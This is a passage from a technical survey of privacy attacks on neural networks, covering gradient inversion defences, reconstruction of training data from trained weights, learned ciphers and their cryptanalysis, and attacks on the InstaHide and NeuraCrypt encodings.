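Large batches are the simplest defence. TIGER gets no signal once the batch has as many tokens as a hidden state has numbers. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers in each hidden state, so this would take 48 texts of 16 tokens each. Other attacks may not share this limit, which comes from the subspace method. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of all the participants' gradients, has a similar effect to enlarging the batch. Wu and colleagues cite image attacks that still work against secure aggregation.

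Clipping shortens an example's gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit. Clipping alone gives little protection to a participant who sends the gradient of one example. If clipping halves the gradient in the three-number example, the server receives (−4, −10, −2) and −2, and dividing the first by the second still gives (2, 5, 1). Clipping also does little against attacks that compare gradients by cosine distance, which ignores length.

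Clipping caps the influence of each example so that a known amount of noise can hide it. Differential privacy combines clipping and noise to bound how much the result can change when one example changes. The bound holds against every attack, including those not yet invented. Geiping and colleagues think differential privacy may be the only way to guarantee security for shared gradients, but they warn that it can make the trained model considerably less accurate.

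Kalikman and colleagues tested noise without clipping, so their results don't show how well TIGER would work against a complete differential privacy scheme. They also tested the attack only at noise levels up to 0.001. When they measured how noise affects the fine-tuned model, its accuracy hardly changed until the noise exceeded 0.01. On that task, participants could apparently have added ten times as much noise as the attack was tested against, with little loss of accuracy.

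Participants can also defend their gradients by compressing them. They can send only the sign of each entry, or prune the gradient by setting all but the largest entries to zero. Zhu and colleagues found pruning the most effective defence that left the training settings unchanged. Wu and colleagues then attacked compressed and noisy gradients with a learned inverse, a network trained to map defended gradients back to the inputs. To train it, the server computes gradients on data similar to the participants' and applies the same defence to them. The table gives the mean squared error for small photographs, one per batch, where a lower error means a more accurate reconstruction.

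| What the participant sends | Gradient matching (Geiping and colleagues) | Gradient matching with a generator | Learned inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full gradient | 0.022 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Signs only | 0.116 | 0.091 | 0.014 |
| The largest 1% of entries | 0.138 | 0.043 | 0.029 |
| The gradient with noise of 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.124 | 0.012 |

All three defences seem to work against the two older attacks. But the learned inverse recovered the main object in each of the four sample images that Wu and colleagues show for these defences. Squared error favours the blurred averages that a learned inverse returns, but the gap between it and the older attacks is large. Training the inverse on about 5,000 images worked nearly as well as training it on 50,000. The experiments used batches of at most four images, and Wu and colleagues expect the inverse to be harder to learn for larger batches.

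The same pattern held for text. From the gradients of a sentence classifier, the learned inverse recovered 62% of the tokens without a defence and 59% after pruning, while an older matching attack, TAG, recovered 8% and 6%. In another experiment, the defence of sending only signs raised TAG's accuracy on a small language model from 74% to 100%, because comparing signs happened to guide the search better than comparing full gradients. A designer should therefore test a defence with attacks built for it, since an unmodified attack may fail only because its loss function no longer suits the data.

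### Training examples in the finished weights

An attacker who has only the final weights sees the combined effect of all the training. The class-level attacks described earlier return a typical member of a class, but Haim and colleagues recovered actual training images from the weights of small classifiers.

Their attack relies on what happens late in training. Take a network Φ that sorts inputs into two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, by the sign of its output. Once it classifies every training example correctly, making the weights larger still lowers the loss, so the weights keep growing while their direction settles. Under certain assumptions, the weights θ approach a direction that satisfies

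θ = Σᵢ λᵢyᵢ ∂Φ(xᵢ; θ)/∂θ,  with every λᵢ ≥ 0

This is one of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend to constrained problems the rule that the slope is zero at a minimum. Under this condition, the weights are a weighted sum of gradients at the training examples. Only examples on the margin, those the network classifies least decisively, can have a λ above zero.

For a linear classifier Φ = w·x, the gradient with respect to w is x. Suppose the training set is (2, 0) and (5, 1) with label 1, and (0, 1) with label −1. Training turns w towards the direction of (0.5, −1), which equals 0.25·(2, 0) − 1·(0, 1). With these weights, the outputs for (2, 0) and (0, 1) are 1 and −1, so both examples are on the margin. The output for (5, 1) is 1.5, so it is off the margin, its coefficient λ is 0, and it adds nothing to the weights.

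The attacker knows θ and must find the examples and their λ values. Haim and colleagues create at least twice as many candidate inputs as there were training examples, assign half of them to each class, and run gradient descent on

‖θ − Σᵢ λᵢyᵢ ∂Φ(xᵢ; θ)/∂θ‖²

with penalties for negative λ values and for pixels outside the allowed range. Their main network had about 4.1 million weights, each of which supplies one equation. Five hundred small colour images contain about 1.5 million numbers, so there seem to be more than enough equations.

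The underlying theorem assumes infinitely small training steps, a two-class logistic loss and a ReLU network without skip connections or biases beyond the first layer. Haim and colleagues stayed close to these assumptions by using fully connected networks, starting from very small first-layer weights and training for a million passes over the whole training set. The attack also worked on a network with biases in every hidden layer and on networks trained with small batches, so it doesn't need every assumption to hold exactly.

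In a test with 20 training points on a circle, the attack recovered all 20 with some noise. Maximising and minimising the network's output recovered seven. From classifiers trained on 500 images, the attack recovered dozens of the training images with slight noise. The good reconstructions were of examples on the margin, and recovery became harder as the training set grew from 50 to 1,000 images.

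Haim and colleagues chose the best reconstructions by comparing them with the training set, which an attacker can't do. For a 500-image classifier, 100 runs with 1,000 candidates each produce 100,000 images, many of which are noise. An attacker could discard candidates whose λ is small and look for images that resemble photographs, but would have trouble proving that any of them was a real training image.

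The solution may not be unique even when there are more equations than unknowns. In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved that without a prior, infinitely many other training sets satisfy the attack's objective equally well. In the linear example, the attacker can replace (2, 0), whose λ is 0.25, with (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), each with λ = 0.125. The sum is still (0.5, −1). The same replacement works in a two-layer ReLU network if the new points activate the same units as the old one and belong to the same class.

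The false examples can be arbitrarily far from the real ones if the training data doesn't span the whole input space. For example, if one corner pixel is zero in every training image, the weights attached to it are zero in the limit, and a false example can have any value there. Knowing the range of valid pixel values rules out the most extreme alternatives, and an attacker trying to recover photographs knows that range. Refael and colleagues confirmed on artificial data and small photographs that the attack works less well the less the attacker knows about the range.

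Studies disagree on whether longer training makes a network's training data easier to recover. Haim and colleagues found that it improved their reconstructions. Refael and colleagues conclude that networks closer to the training limit are less exposed, because false examples can then lie further from the true ones. But their argument doesn't account for prior knowledge about the data, such as the known range of pixel values used in the earlier experiments, so a designer shouldn't rely on long training as a defence.

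*Data Reconstruction* (2026) also says that weak priors may leave the true examples undetermined, and that the theory behind the attack is still incomplete. A larger network may leak more of its training data. In *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026), reconstructions of 100 training examples improved as the network got wider.

Scale remains the main limit. Researchers extended the method to more than two classes in 2023 and to networks that build on pretrained ones in 2024, but according to *ImpMIA* (2025), all these attacks work only on simple models trained on at most a few thousand examples. *ImpMIA* applies the same condition to an easier problem, membership inference, in which the attacker already has a pool of records and wants to know which were in the training set.

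## Ciphers that neural networks learn by adversarial training

The networks in the previous sections leaked their inputs, but they had not been trained to hide them. Abadi and Andersen introduced adversarial neural cryptography, which trains networks to hide an input. Two of the networks, Alice and Bob, share a key that the third, Eve, lacks. The networks are not given an encryption method, so they have to learn one by gradient descent on their weights.

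### Training against an eavesdropper

Let d be the number of bits that a guess gets wrong, with an undecided output counting as half a bit. Eve's training minimises d(P, P_Eve), where P is the plaintext and P_Eve is Eve's guess. Alice and Bob could try to make Bob's error small and Eve's as large as possible, but an Eve that gets every bit wrong can get every bit right by flipping its answers. Abadi and Andersen therefore wanted an Eve that does no better and no worse than chance. For N-bit messages, Alice and Bob minimise

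d(P, P_Bob) + ((N/2 − d(P, P_Eve)) / (N/2))²

With 16 bits, the second term is 0 when Eve gets eight bits wrong and 1 when it gets none or all of them wrong. Squaring made training more reliable, but it also makes the penalty for small leaks very small, only about 0.06 if Eve gets six bits wrong. Abadi and Andersen acknowledge that their finished ciphers leak slightly for this reason.

Alice's first layer connects every input to every output, so it can combine any message bit with any key bit. Convolutional layers then apply the same small functions along the whole resulting list of numbers, and the last one outputs the ciphertext. The design lets the networks learn XOR but doesn't force them to use it. Bob's network has the same design but its own weights, and Eve's is similar but has no key input.

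Training uses random messages and keys, and alternates between training Alice and Bob on one batch and training Eve on two. In one successful 16-bit run, Bob and Eve both got better at recovering the messages at first. Around step 10,000, Alice and Bob began to prevent Eve from recovering them, and by about step 15,000 Eve's accuracy was again close to chance.

### What fresh eavesdroppers could still read

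The Eve trained alongside Alice and Bob is a poor test of the finished cipher, because Alice has adapted to that particular network. Abadi and Andersen therefore froze Alice and Bob and trained five new Eves from scratch against each cipher, for up to 250,000 steps per Eve.

Six of twenty 16-bit runs failed before the test with fresh Eves, because Bob made too many errors or Eve made too few. The other fourteen seemed secure. In those runs, the fresh Eves got between 4.67 and 6.97 bits wrong, with a mean of 6.1. Random guessing would get 8 wrong on average. Abadi and Andersen counted a run as a success if Eve still got at least six bits wrong, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. Ten of the twenty runs met it.

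Information theory turns these error counts into a rough leak. If Eve gets a random bit wrong with probability q, it has learned 1 − h(q) bits about it, where

h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

With a mean of 6.1 wrong bits, the error rate per bit is q ≈ 0.38, and the cipher leaks about 0.04 bits per message bit, or 0.66 bits per message. In the worst case, with 4.67 wrong bits, it leaks about 0.13 bits per message bit, or 2.1 bits per message.

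These figures assume that the message bits are random and independent, which they were, and that Eve's errors are spread evenly over them. An Eve that recovered four bits perfectly and guessed the other twelve would also get six wrong on average, but it would have four bits of information about the message. The calculation therefore gives a minimum, and a better eavesdropper might extract more.

Even the minimum is enough for the cipher to fail the two-message game from the first section. The adversary submits a random message and the same message with every bit flipped, then runs a fresh Eve on the ciphertext. One randomly chosen bit of Eve's guess identifies the encrypted message correctly about 62% of the time. Because the game always encrypts the first message of each pair or always the second, a majority vote over 100 pairs would be right about 99% of the time.

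Abadi and Andersen also tried public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt but only Bob can decrypt. A fourth network turned Bob's secret into a public key that every network received. In most runs, a fresh Eve could decrypt the messages nearly as well as Bob. One run withstood five fresh Eves, but after Alice and Bob trained further, Eve could read their messages. Abadi and Andersen think this run had probably stumbled on security by obscurity, although they couldn't rule out that the networks had learned matrix operations that are hard to invert.

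In another experiment, Alice received three correlated numbers and had to publish an estimate of a fourth without revealing the third. By the end of training, Eve's estimate of the third number was no better than that of a network whose only information was that number's distribution. But Eve was trained to minimise squared error, which may not fall when information leaks. Suppose the published values revealed the size of the third number but not its sign. If both signs were equally likely, Eve's best estimate would still be zero, so its average error wouldn't fall.

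### A learned cipher simple enough to write down

Abadi and Andersen didn't work out what method their networks had learned. They could tell it wasn't XOR, because flipping one key bit strongly changed three to six of the 16 ciphertext numbers and slightly changed others. In *Learning Perfectly Secure Cryptography to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* (2018), Coutinho, de Oliveira Albuquerque and colleagues used a much smaller network, CryptoNet, so that they could work out what cipher it had learned.

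CryptoNet turns a 0 bit into the angle 0 and a 1 bit into the angle π. It multiplies these angles by a weight matrix and turns each resulting angle a into a ciphertext value, (1 − cos a)/2. Adding angles then works like XOR. For example, two 1 bits give π + π = 2π, which becomes 0. If all weights are whole numbers, each ciphertext bit is the XOR of the inputs that have odd weights. Alice and Bob share one network, so encrypting the ciphertext again with the same key must return the message.

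Coutinho and colleagues trained this network without an Eve, with an Eve like Abadi and Andersen's, and with an Eve that plays the two-message game. The table shows the number of runs in which the network learned a one-time pad.

| Message length | No Eve (10 runs) | Eve sees only the ciphertext (20 runs) | Eve plays the two-message game (20 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0 | 2 | 19 |
| 8 bits | 0 | 2 | 20 |
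| 16 bits | 0 | 0 | 19 |

Without an Eve, Alice and Bob always communicated perfectly, but their training did not reward using the key. One of these networks just swapped some of the message bits.

With the ciphertext-only Eve, Bob could decrypt perfectly in 49 of the 60 runs, but only four of those ciphers were one-time pads. One insecure 8-bit cipher used the same key bit k₀ for two message bits:

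c₁ = p₃ ⊕ k₀,  c₃ = p₁ ⊕ k₀

where ⊕ stands for XOR. Combining the two ciphertext bits cancels the key and leaves p₁ ⊕ p₃, so anyone can tell whether the two message bits are equal. The cipher reused two more key bits in the same way. Each ciphertext therefore reveals three bits of information about an 8-bit message and rules out seven of every eight possible messages.

Eve's score doesn't show this leak. Knowing that p₁ and p₃ are equal doesn't reveal whether both are 0 or both are 1, so Eve still gets half of the random message bits wrong. The true leak from Abadi and Andersen's ciphers could likewise be well above the 0.66 bits calculated from Eve's errors.

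The stronger Eve can use a relation such as p₁ ⊕ p₃ directly, by checking which of the two messages satisfies it. Coutinho and colleagues also trained this Eve on 60 batches for every three that Alice and Bob received. Against this Eve, 58 of 60 runs produced a one-time pad.

This success depended on a favourable set-up. Coutinho and colleagues built both CryptoNet and the stronger Eve around XOR, and the messages were at most 16 bits long. They also rounded the weights to whole numbers before judging the ciphers, which matters a great deal. Suppose a message bit has a weight of 1 but its key bit has a weight of 0.9. The four possible pairs then give four different ciphertext values:

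| Message bit | Key bit | Ciphertext value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.976 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.024 |

Real-valued ciphertexts can leak information in ways that binary ones can't. In this case, rounding the ciphertext values gives a correct one-time pad, but anyone who sees them to three decimal places can read both the message and the key.

Coutinho and colleagues advise against using neural networks for encryption in real systems. They leave open whether a network can learn to protect a long message with a short key, as practical ciphers do.

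### Searching for the message and the key together

The Eves in these experiments had to learn a single function that turns ciphertexts into messages. A real attacker would probably also have Alice's weights. With the weights and one ciphertext, the attacker can run gradient descent on the message and the key together, minimising

‖A(p, k) − C‖²

where A is Alice's network and C is the ciphertext. There seems to be no published attempt to read messages from a learned cipher this way, so what follows is a derivation, not an experimental result.

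The one-time pad is a useful test case. If 1 stands for the bit 0 and −1 for the bit 1, XOR becomes ordinary multiplication, which is differentiable. For one bit, c = pk, the loss is L = (pk − c)², and its derivatives are

∂L/∂p = 2(pk − c)k,  ∂L/∂k = 2(pk − c)p

Suppose the attacker sees c = 1. With small steps, a search that starts at p = k = 0.5 ends at p = k = 1, and one that starts at p = k = −0.5 ends at p = k = −1. Both fit the ciphertext perfectly, but they give opposite message bits. (A search that starts at zero never moves, because both derivatives are zero there.)

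Changing the signs of the message p and the key k together never changes the loss. If one starting point leads to one value of a message bit, the starting point with opposite signs leads to the other value. Random starts therefore return both values equally often, whatever the ciphertext, so gradient descent reveals nothing about the message if the key is fresh and random.

If the attacker knows the message, p is fixed at 1 or −1 and only k is unknown. The loss is then a parabola in k with its minimum at k = pc, and gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 reaches it in one step from any starting point. The attacker could also find the key by XORing the message with the ciphertext. If the parties never reuse the key, the attacker has no further use for it.

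Reusing the key gives the attacker information about the messages even if the attacker knows none of them. Two messages p₁ and p₂ give c₁ = p₁k and c₂ = p₂k, and since k² = 1, c₁c₂ = p₁p₂. In bits, the XOR of the ciphertexts equals the XOR of the messages. For example, the key 0110 turns the messages 1011 and 0010 into 1101 and 0100, and the XOR of each pair is 1001.

The joint search still finds two answers for each position, but no longer all four combinations of message bits. If the attacker correctly guesses a word in one message, the XOR of the two messages reveals the text at the same positions in the other. A prior such as "both messages are English" can therefore be enough to recover both.

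A learned cipher may be weaker than the one-time pad even when the key is fresh. Abadi and Andersen's 16-bit cipher outputs 16 real numbers, which can hold far more information than the 32 bits of message and key. As in the example with a weight of 0.9, different message-key pairs will probably give at least slightly different ciphertexts, so an attacker who sees the exact values may find that only one pair fits.

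With 16-bit messages and keys, there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, pairs of message and key, and Alice is small enough that a computer could try them all without using gradients. With 64-bit messages and keys there are 2¹²⁸ pairs, far too many to try, so gradient descent becomes more attractive. The attacker would have to relax the bits to real numbers, as in the attacks on language-model prompts.

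This search could get stuck, but two features of the cipher would make it easier. Alice computes a smooth function, and each key bit strongly affects only a few of the ciphertext numbers, so a mostly correct key should give a mostly correct ciphertext. Cryptographers design standard ciphers so that a single wrong key bit scrambles the whole output. If Alice rounded its output to bits before sending it, the attacker would lose most of the extra detail in those numbers, but Bob would have to learn to decrypt the rounded values.

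### Forging messages instead of reading them

The closest published attack is in Xiong, Cai and colleagues, in *Towards Neural Network-based Communication System*. They encrypted images with a fixed key built into the encoder, so every message used the same key, which Abadi and Andersen had ruled out. In their "target fraud" attack, the attacker obtains the ciphertext cₜ of, say, a handwritten 0. The attacker then takes a picture p of another digit and searches for an altered picture p′ that minimises

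λ₁‖p′ − p‖ + λ₂‖cₜ − A(p′)‖

This is the objective from the section on the basic method, with closeness to p as the prior. An attempt succeeds if a classifier still labels p′ as its original digit but labels Bob's decrypted picture as a 0. The best version succeeded 97.4% of the time on pictures of handwritten digits, 83.1% on clothing and 39.2% on a set of 100 kinds of object. Xiong and colleagues don't say which optimisation method they used.

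The attack forges a message rather than recovering one. The same search could mislead someone who used it to read messages, because p′ looked like one digit while its ciphertext decrypted to another.

Xiong and colleagues also tested a simpler attack that replaced a ciphertext in transit. The attacker got many pictures of the target digit encrypted, averaged their ciphertexts and sent the average to Bob. A classifier recognised the decrypted picture as the target digit 99.5% of the time. Averaging can work only because similar pictures have similar ciphertexts under a fixed key, which a secure cipher would prevent. Xiong and colleagues then trained a new system in which each user has a separate key. The same attack succeeded 17.7% of the time against this system, compared with 10% by chance, but they didn't adapt the attack to it.

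Researchers have used gradients to find keys, but for conventional ciphers rather than learned ones. *Dreaming of Keys* does this with known plaintexts. Kim and Lee (2026) study neural versions of standard ciphers that leak part of the key when they accept real numbers as inputs.

### Agreeing on a key by synchronising networks

Abadi and Andersen assumed that Alice and Bob already share a key. Fourteen years earlier, Kinzel and Kanter's *Neural Cryptography* (2002) described how two networks could create a shared key while an eavesdropper listens.

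Each party has a network with three units, and each unit has N secret weights, which are whole numbers from −L to L. In every round, both networks receive the same public random inputs, each 1 or −1. Each unit computes the weighted sum of its inputs and keeps only the sign. Each party then announces the product of its network's three signs. The parties change their weights only if the two products match, in which case each party adds the inputs to the weights of the units whose sign equals the product. A weight that would go past L or −L stays at the limit.

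The limits on the weights make the two networks converge. Suppose L = 3, two corresponding weights are 2 and −1, and both move up by one in four successive rounds. The first weight stops at the limit of 3, so the pair becomes 3 and 0, then 3 and 1, 3 and 2, and 3 and 3. Once all the weights agree, they change in the same way in both networks, so the networks stay identical. With N = 100 and L = 3, the weights take about 400 rounds to agree, and the parties can then use them as a key.

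An eavesdropper who imitates one party with a third network needs about 1,000 times as long on average. Klimov, Mityagin and Shamir, in *Analysis of Neural Cryptography*, explained why. The two parties skip a round when their outputs disagree, but the eavesdropper can't make them skip a round when its own output disagrees. Suppose each unit has the same sign in two networks with probability p. In a simplified version with two units, the probability that a given unit makes the same move in both parties' networks is

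p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

For the eavesdropper and one of the parties, the probability is only p. If p is 0.8, the probability is 94% for the two parties and 80% for the eavesdropper and one party. This difference is enough for the parties' networks to converge while the eavesdropper's drifts away.

Klimov and colleagues then broke the scheme in three ways:

- **Genetic attack.** The attacker runs a population of up to about 2,500 networks. When the parties update their weights, the attacker replaces each network with four copies, one for each combination of hidden signs that fits the announcement. Once the population is full, the attacker deletes networks whose outputs are wrong. In more than half of the tests, at least one network had matched a party's weights before the parties were fully synchronised.
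- **Geometric attack.** When the attacker's network gives the wrong output, the attacker flips the sign of the unit whose weighted sum is closest to zero, since that sign is the one most likely to be wrong. With 100 random starts, the probability that at least one network synchronised with the first party before the second party did was over 90%.
- **Probabilistic attack.** The attacker keeps a probability for every possible value of every weight and updates these after each announcement. By the time the parties finished, the attacker was usually almost certain of the correct weights.

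None of these attacks used gradient descent on the inputs. The inputs were already public, and the secret was a set of whole-number weights behind a sign function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. The mechanism that makes the scheme work also helped the attackers. As weights repeatedly hit their limits, their starting values matter less and less, so an attacker can find the final weights without learning the initial ones.

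Kinzel and Kanter replied that the parties could choose a larger L. The share of attackers who synchronise falls exponentially with L, while the time the parties need grows only as L². *Genetic attack on neural cryptography* (2005) reports the same pattern for the geometric attack, then strengthens that attack with a genetic algorithm. Cryptographers look for such a gap between the parties' work and the attacker's, but the evidence for this one covers only the attacks that someone has tried. The original proposal had also cited the failure of one obvious attack, and three better attacks appeared within a year. Kinzel and Kanter concede that nobody can prove there are no others.

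Coutinho and colleagues list three other neural ciphers from 2004 to 2010 that used chaotic neural networks as a source of randomness, and cryptanalysts broke all three.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Some recent designs still rely on a neural Eve. *Diffusion-enabled Secure Semantic Communication Against Eavesdropping* (2025) adds a small learned disturbance to a transmitted signal. When the sender knows the eavesdropper's network, training adjusts the disturbance to make that network wrong as often as possible. Abadi and Andersen deliberately avoided this objective.

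*Variational Secret Common Randomness Extraction* (2025) trains two parties to derive a shared secret from related measurements. It penalises an estimate of how much information reaches Eve, which is a better target than Eve's error rate. But the estimate comes from the outputs of one Eve network, so a leak that this Eve can't detect may go unpenalised.

People still propose adversarial neural cryptography for practical use, such as securing smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). A reviewer of the smart contract proposal objects in PeerJ's *Review History* that it overstates the need for something more advanced than existing encryption.

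A stronger test is to train a network to play the two-message game. Calderon, Johansson and Günlü (2026) do this in *Evaluating PQC KEMs, Combiners, and Cascade Encryption via Adaptive IND-CPA Testing*, but for schemes that cryptographers designed, including some meant to withstand quantum computers. Learned ciphers seem to attract less scrutiny. Höbbel, Kavalir and colleagues (2026), in *Current trends in AI-Aided Cryptography*, reviewed 90 publications from 2021 to 2025 and found that most of the work was on cryptanalysis and hashing, with much less on encryption. A designer could already run the same test on a learned cipher. If the network won, that would show the cipher is insecure, but a loss would show only that this network couldn't tell the ciphertexts apart.

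## Neural encodings meant to hide private training data

With instance encoding, a hospital could transform each of its X-rays and publish the results with the diagnoses, so that anyone can train a classifier on them directly. The classifier should be nearly as accurate as one trained on the original X-rays, but nobody should be able to work out what the originals looked like. This differs from a cipher, which has a recipient who needs to recover the original data.

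Among the established alternatives, cryptographic protocols can train a network on encrypted data but slow training enormously, and differential privacy usually makes the model less accurate. An encoding would avoid both problems if it could hide the data while keeping it useful for training. *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (Carlini, Deng and colleagues, 2020) contrasts publishing the images unchanged, which keeps them fully useful but hides nothing, with replacing every image with the same constant, which hides everything but makes the images useless. Any encoding between these extremes has to preserve some systematic difference between, say, healthy and diseased lungs, and an attacker can look for systematic differences too.

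### Mixing images and flipping signs

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, proposed an encoding that won second place in that year's Bell Labs Prize. It doesn't use a neural network. To encode a private image x₁:

1. Pick a second private image x₂ at random, and k − 2 images p₁, p₂, … from a large public collection. The recommended k is 4 to 6.
2. Add the k images together with random weights λ that sum to 1, none of them above 0.65. Mix the labels of the two private images in the same proportions.
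3. Flip the sign of each pixel with probability 1/2. Pixel values are centred on zero, so both signs occur anyway.

The result is s ⊙ (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃p₁ + …), where s is the list of random signs. Every encoding uses fresh weights, images and signs, and every pass through the training data uses fresh encodings. With k = 6, a classifier of small photographs was about 90% accurate, compared with 95% for ordinary training and 72% for differential privacy.

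Huang and colleagues added the sign flips because mixing alone isn't safe. Without them, an attacker can test each public image separately instead of trying every combination, because images in the mixture correlate with it more strongly than images that aren't. The random signs disrupt this test. Huang and colleagues estimated that with ten million public images, an attack would take about 10^(7(k − 2)) steps, or 10²⁸ for k = 6. They supported the estimate by relating the search to a problem that is hard for arbitrary lists of pixel values, but conceded that photographs aren't arbitrary.

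### Getting the private images back

The designers published a challenge of 5,000 encodings made from 100 private images with k = 6. Each private image therefore went into about 100 encodings. Carlini and colleagues recovered all 100 images as follows:

1. Take the absolute value of every pixel. This makes the sign flips irrelevant, since they never changed the size of a mixed value.
2. Train a network to judge whether two encodings share a private image. The attackers made their own encodings for this from public datasets, and the network was right 91% of the time. Running it on every pair in the challenge took ten minutes.
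3. Build groups by starting from each encoding and repeatedly adding the most similar others, then reduce these to 100 groups, one for each private image. A second network compares an encoding with four members of a group at once, which raises the accuracy to 96%. A standard assignment algorithm then places every encoding in exactly two groups.
4. Read λ₁ and λ₂ from the published labels, which InstaHide mixed in the same proportions. If both private images have the same label, only the sum is visible, so the attack assumes that the two weights are equal.
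5. Treat the public images as noise, and use gradient descent to find the private images that leave the least noise to explain.

A single pixel shows why this works. Suppose its value in the private image is 0.8, its weight is always 0.5, and the other images add 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1 in three encodings. The mixed values are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. Whatever signs InstaHide gives them, their average size is 0.4, and dividing by 0.5 gives 0.8. (It could also be −0.8, because averaging the sizes loses the sign.)

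The gradient descent in step 5 works in input space, adjusting the images themselves, but it inverts the mixing formula rather than a neural network. The attack uses neural networks only to sort the encodings and, at the end, to correct the colours.

The whole attack on the challenge took less than an hour. Exact recovery was impossible because the public images added too many unknowns, but the recovered pictures looked nearly identical to the originals. The designers hadn't released the originals, so the attackers got a reference copy by exploiting InstaHide's random number generator, which isn't suitable for cryptography. They tried all 2³² of its possible starting values, which revealed the signs, weights and groupings. That flaw is easy to fix, and the main attack doesn't depend on it.

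Mixing in more images (a larger k) makes the attack more effective, because the public images average out more completely. Publishing only one encoding of each image isn't a reliable defence either. An attacker who knows the public collection can use a network to predict the missing signs, then subtract the public images that most resemble the mixture. On 100 encodings with k = 4, this attack identified all three public images 69% of the time.

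Huang and colleagues replied that the main attack's running time grows with the cube of the number of private images, so ten times as many images would take a thousand times as long. They also said that InstaHide is typically used in federated learning, where the server sees only gradients computed from the encodings and would first have to recover the encodings. This is a real obstacle, but they had argued for using InstaHide in federated learning on the grounds that even an attacker who held every encoding couldn't recover the images, and that argument no longer works. *Fantastyc* (2024), a design for federated learning, still advises participants to use InstaHide on the grounds that the mixing weights seem hard to obtain, although the attackers in the challenge read those weights from the labels.

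### What every useful encoding gives away

Carlini and colleagues also proved that no useful encoding can be as secure as a good cipher. In their test, which resembles the two-message game, the attacker chooses two datasets that differ in one example but not in its label, receives the encoding of one dataset, and has to say which was encoded. If models trained on the encodings classify at least 51% of original images correctly, some attacker wins with probability exceeding 1/2 by about 1/(3n), where n is the number of examples.

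The proof starts with two datasets that are easy to tell apart, one labelled by some rule and the other by its reverse. The attacker trains a model on the encoded dataset and checks whether the model's predictions mostly follow or mostly contradict the rule. The proof then turns one dataset into the other by replacing one example at a time, passing through a second rule so that both datasets at each step have correct labels under a common rule. This takes about 3n replacements. The attacker can tell the first dataset from the last, so at least one replacement must make a difference of about 1/(3n) or more.

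The theorem assumes yes-or-no labels and at least two possible rules, each of which splits the examples evenly. It also assumes that the encoder's only information about the rule comes from the dataset, since an encoder with the rule built in could release it and discard the images. With 1,000 examples, the guaranteed advantage is only about 0.0003. That might not matter to any one patient, but it's far more than cryptographers accept.

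Under a second theorem, the attacker has a much larger advantage if the encodings support many unrelated tasks. Suppose people can train classifiers on them to predict 20 independent yes-or-no properties, each with 80% accuracy. About 16 of the 20 predictions will match the image that produced an encoding, while about ten will match an unrelated image by chance, so the attacker can usually tell which of two candidate images was encoded. If the encodings support only one task, then by a third theorem either the attacker can tell some images apart or the scheme can be used to build an almost perfect classifier for that task.

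These theorems concern telling candidates apart, so they don't rule out an encoding that fails this test but still prevents anyone from reconstructing a picture. They also assume that the encoder has no secret key.

### A secret network that nobody trains

Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt*, gave the encoder a key. Each hospital draws the weights of a network at random, never trains it, and keeps the weights secret. The network then encodes every X-ray in the dataset:

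1. Cut the 256 × 256 pixel X-ray into 256 patches of 16 × 16 pixels.
2. Pass each patch through the same random layers, which turn it into 2,048 numbers.
3. Add a secret vector that depends on the patch's position, then apply a ReLU and one more random layer.
4. Shuffle the 256 results, using a new order for every X-ray.

The position vectors let a classifier learn where a patch came from even though the order is gone. Classifiers trained on the encodings detected five chest conditions about as well as classifiers trained on the X-rays. Two hospitals could also pool their data while each used its own secret network, with almost no loss of accuracy.

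The design imitates an ideal encoder that replaces each image with a random image with the same diagnosis, using a secret one-to-one table. The published data would then reveal nothing beyond the diagnoses. Nobody can build that table without knowing every possible image and its diagnosis, so Yala and colleagues used a random network instead. They said that the ideal encoder's guarantee doesn't apply to the random network.

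They therefore tested the network against an attacker who had all the X-rays and all the encodings but didn't know which belonged together. The attacker trained a copy of the secret network until its outputs had the same overall statistics as the real encodings. This worked fairly well against a single linear layer. Against NeuraCrypt, the copy's squared error was more than four times that of always guessing the average encoding. The result was encouraging, but the test covered only one way of using the attacker's data.

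### Matching X-rays to their encodings

The designers also published a challenge in which the attacker receives 14,643 X-rays and their encodings in scrambled order and has to pair them up. Random pairing would get about one right. In *NeuraCrypt is not private*, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) paired all of them correctly in under six hours on one machine.

They started with a score for how likely it is that a given patch produced a given encoded patch. Because the architecture was public, they could generate any number of random encoders and train two networks on the resulting pairs. They gave these networks only summary statistics, such as the mean and spread of the numbers in a patch and in its encoding. The score was correct up to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, probably because random ReLU layers preserve some of these statistics whatever their weights are. For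 example, if a patch has more contrast, the numbers in its encoding tend to vary more.

The attack compares a whole X-ray with an encoding by finding the one-to-one pairing of their patches with the best total score. This comparison was more than 95% accurate, but each X-ray has one right encoding and 14,642 wrong ones, so even a 1% error rate would produce about 146 false matches. The first attempt to pair all the X-rays with encodings got only about 2% right.

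The attackers then undid the shuffle by exploiting a weakness in the position vectors. The network adds the same vector to patches from the same position in every X-ray, so their encodings are slightly similar. The attackers took one encoded X-ray as a reference and rearranged the patches of all the others to match its order. This left one unknown order for the whole dataset, which they found by comparing the rearranged encodings with the X-rays from the first pairing. Most of those pairs were wrong, but the wrong pairs didn't consistently favor any particular order, so the few correct ones determined the result.

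Once the attackers knew where each patch belonged, they could compare X-rays and encodings position by position. This raised the share of correct pairs to about half, and further rounds of aligning and matching raised it to 100%. The attack also worked perfectly on 10,000 ordinary photographs, even when the attackers encoded them with a network of depth 15 instead of the designers' 7.

### Copying the secret encoder

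Correct pairs also allow the attacker to copy the secret network. Let xᵢ be an X-ray and yᵢ its encoding with the patches back in order. The attacker starts a network T′ of the same design from random weights and uses gradient descent to minimise

Σᵢ ‖T′(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖

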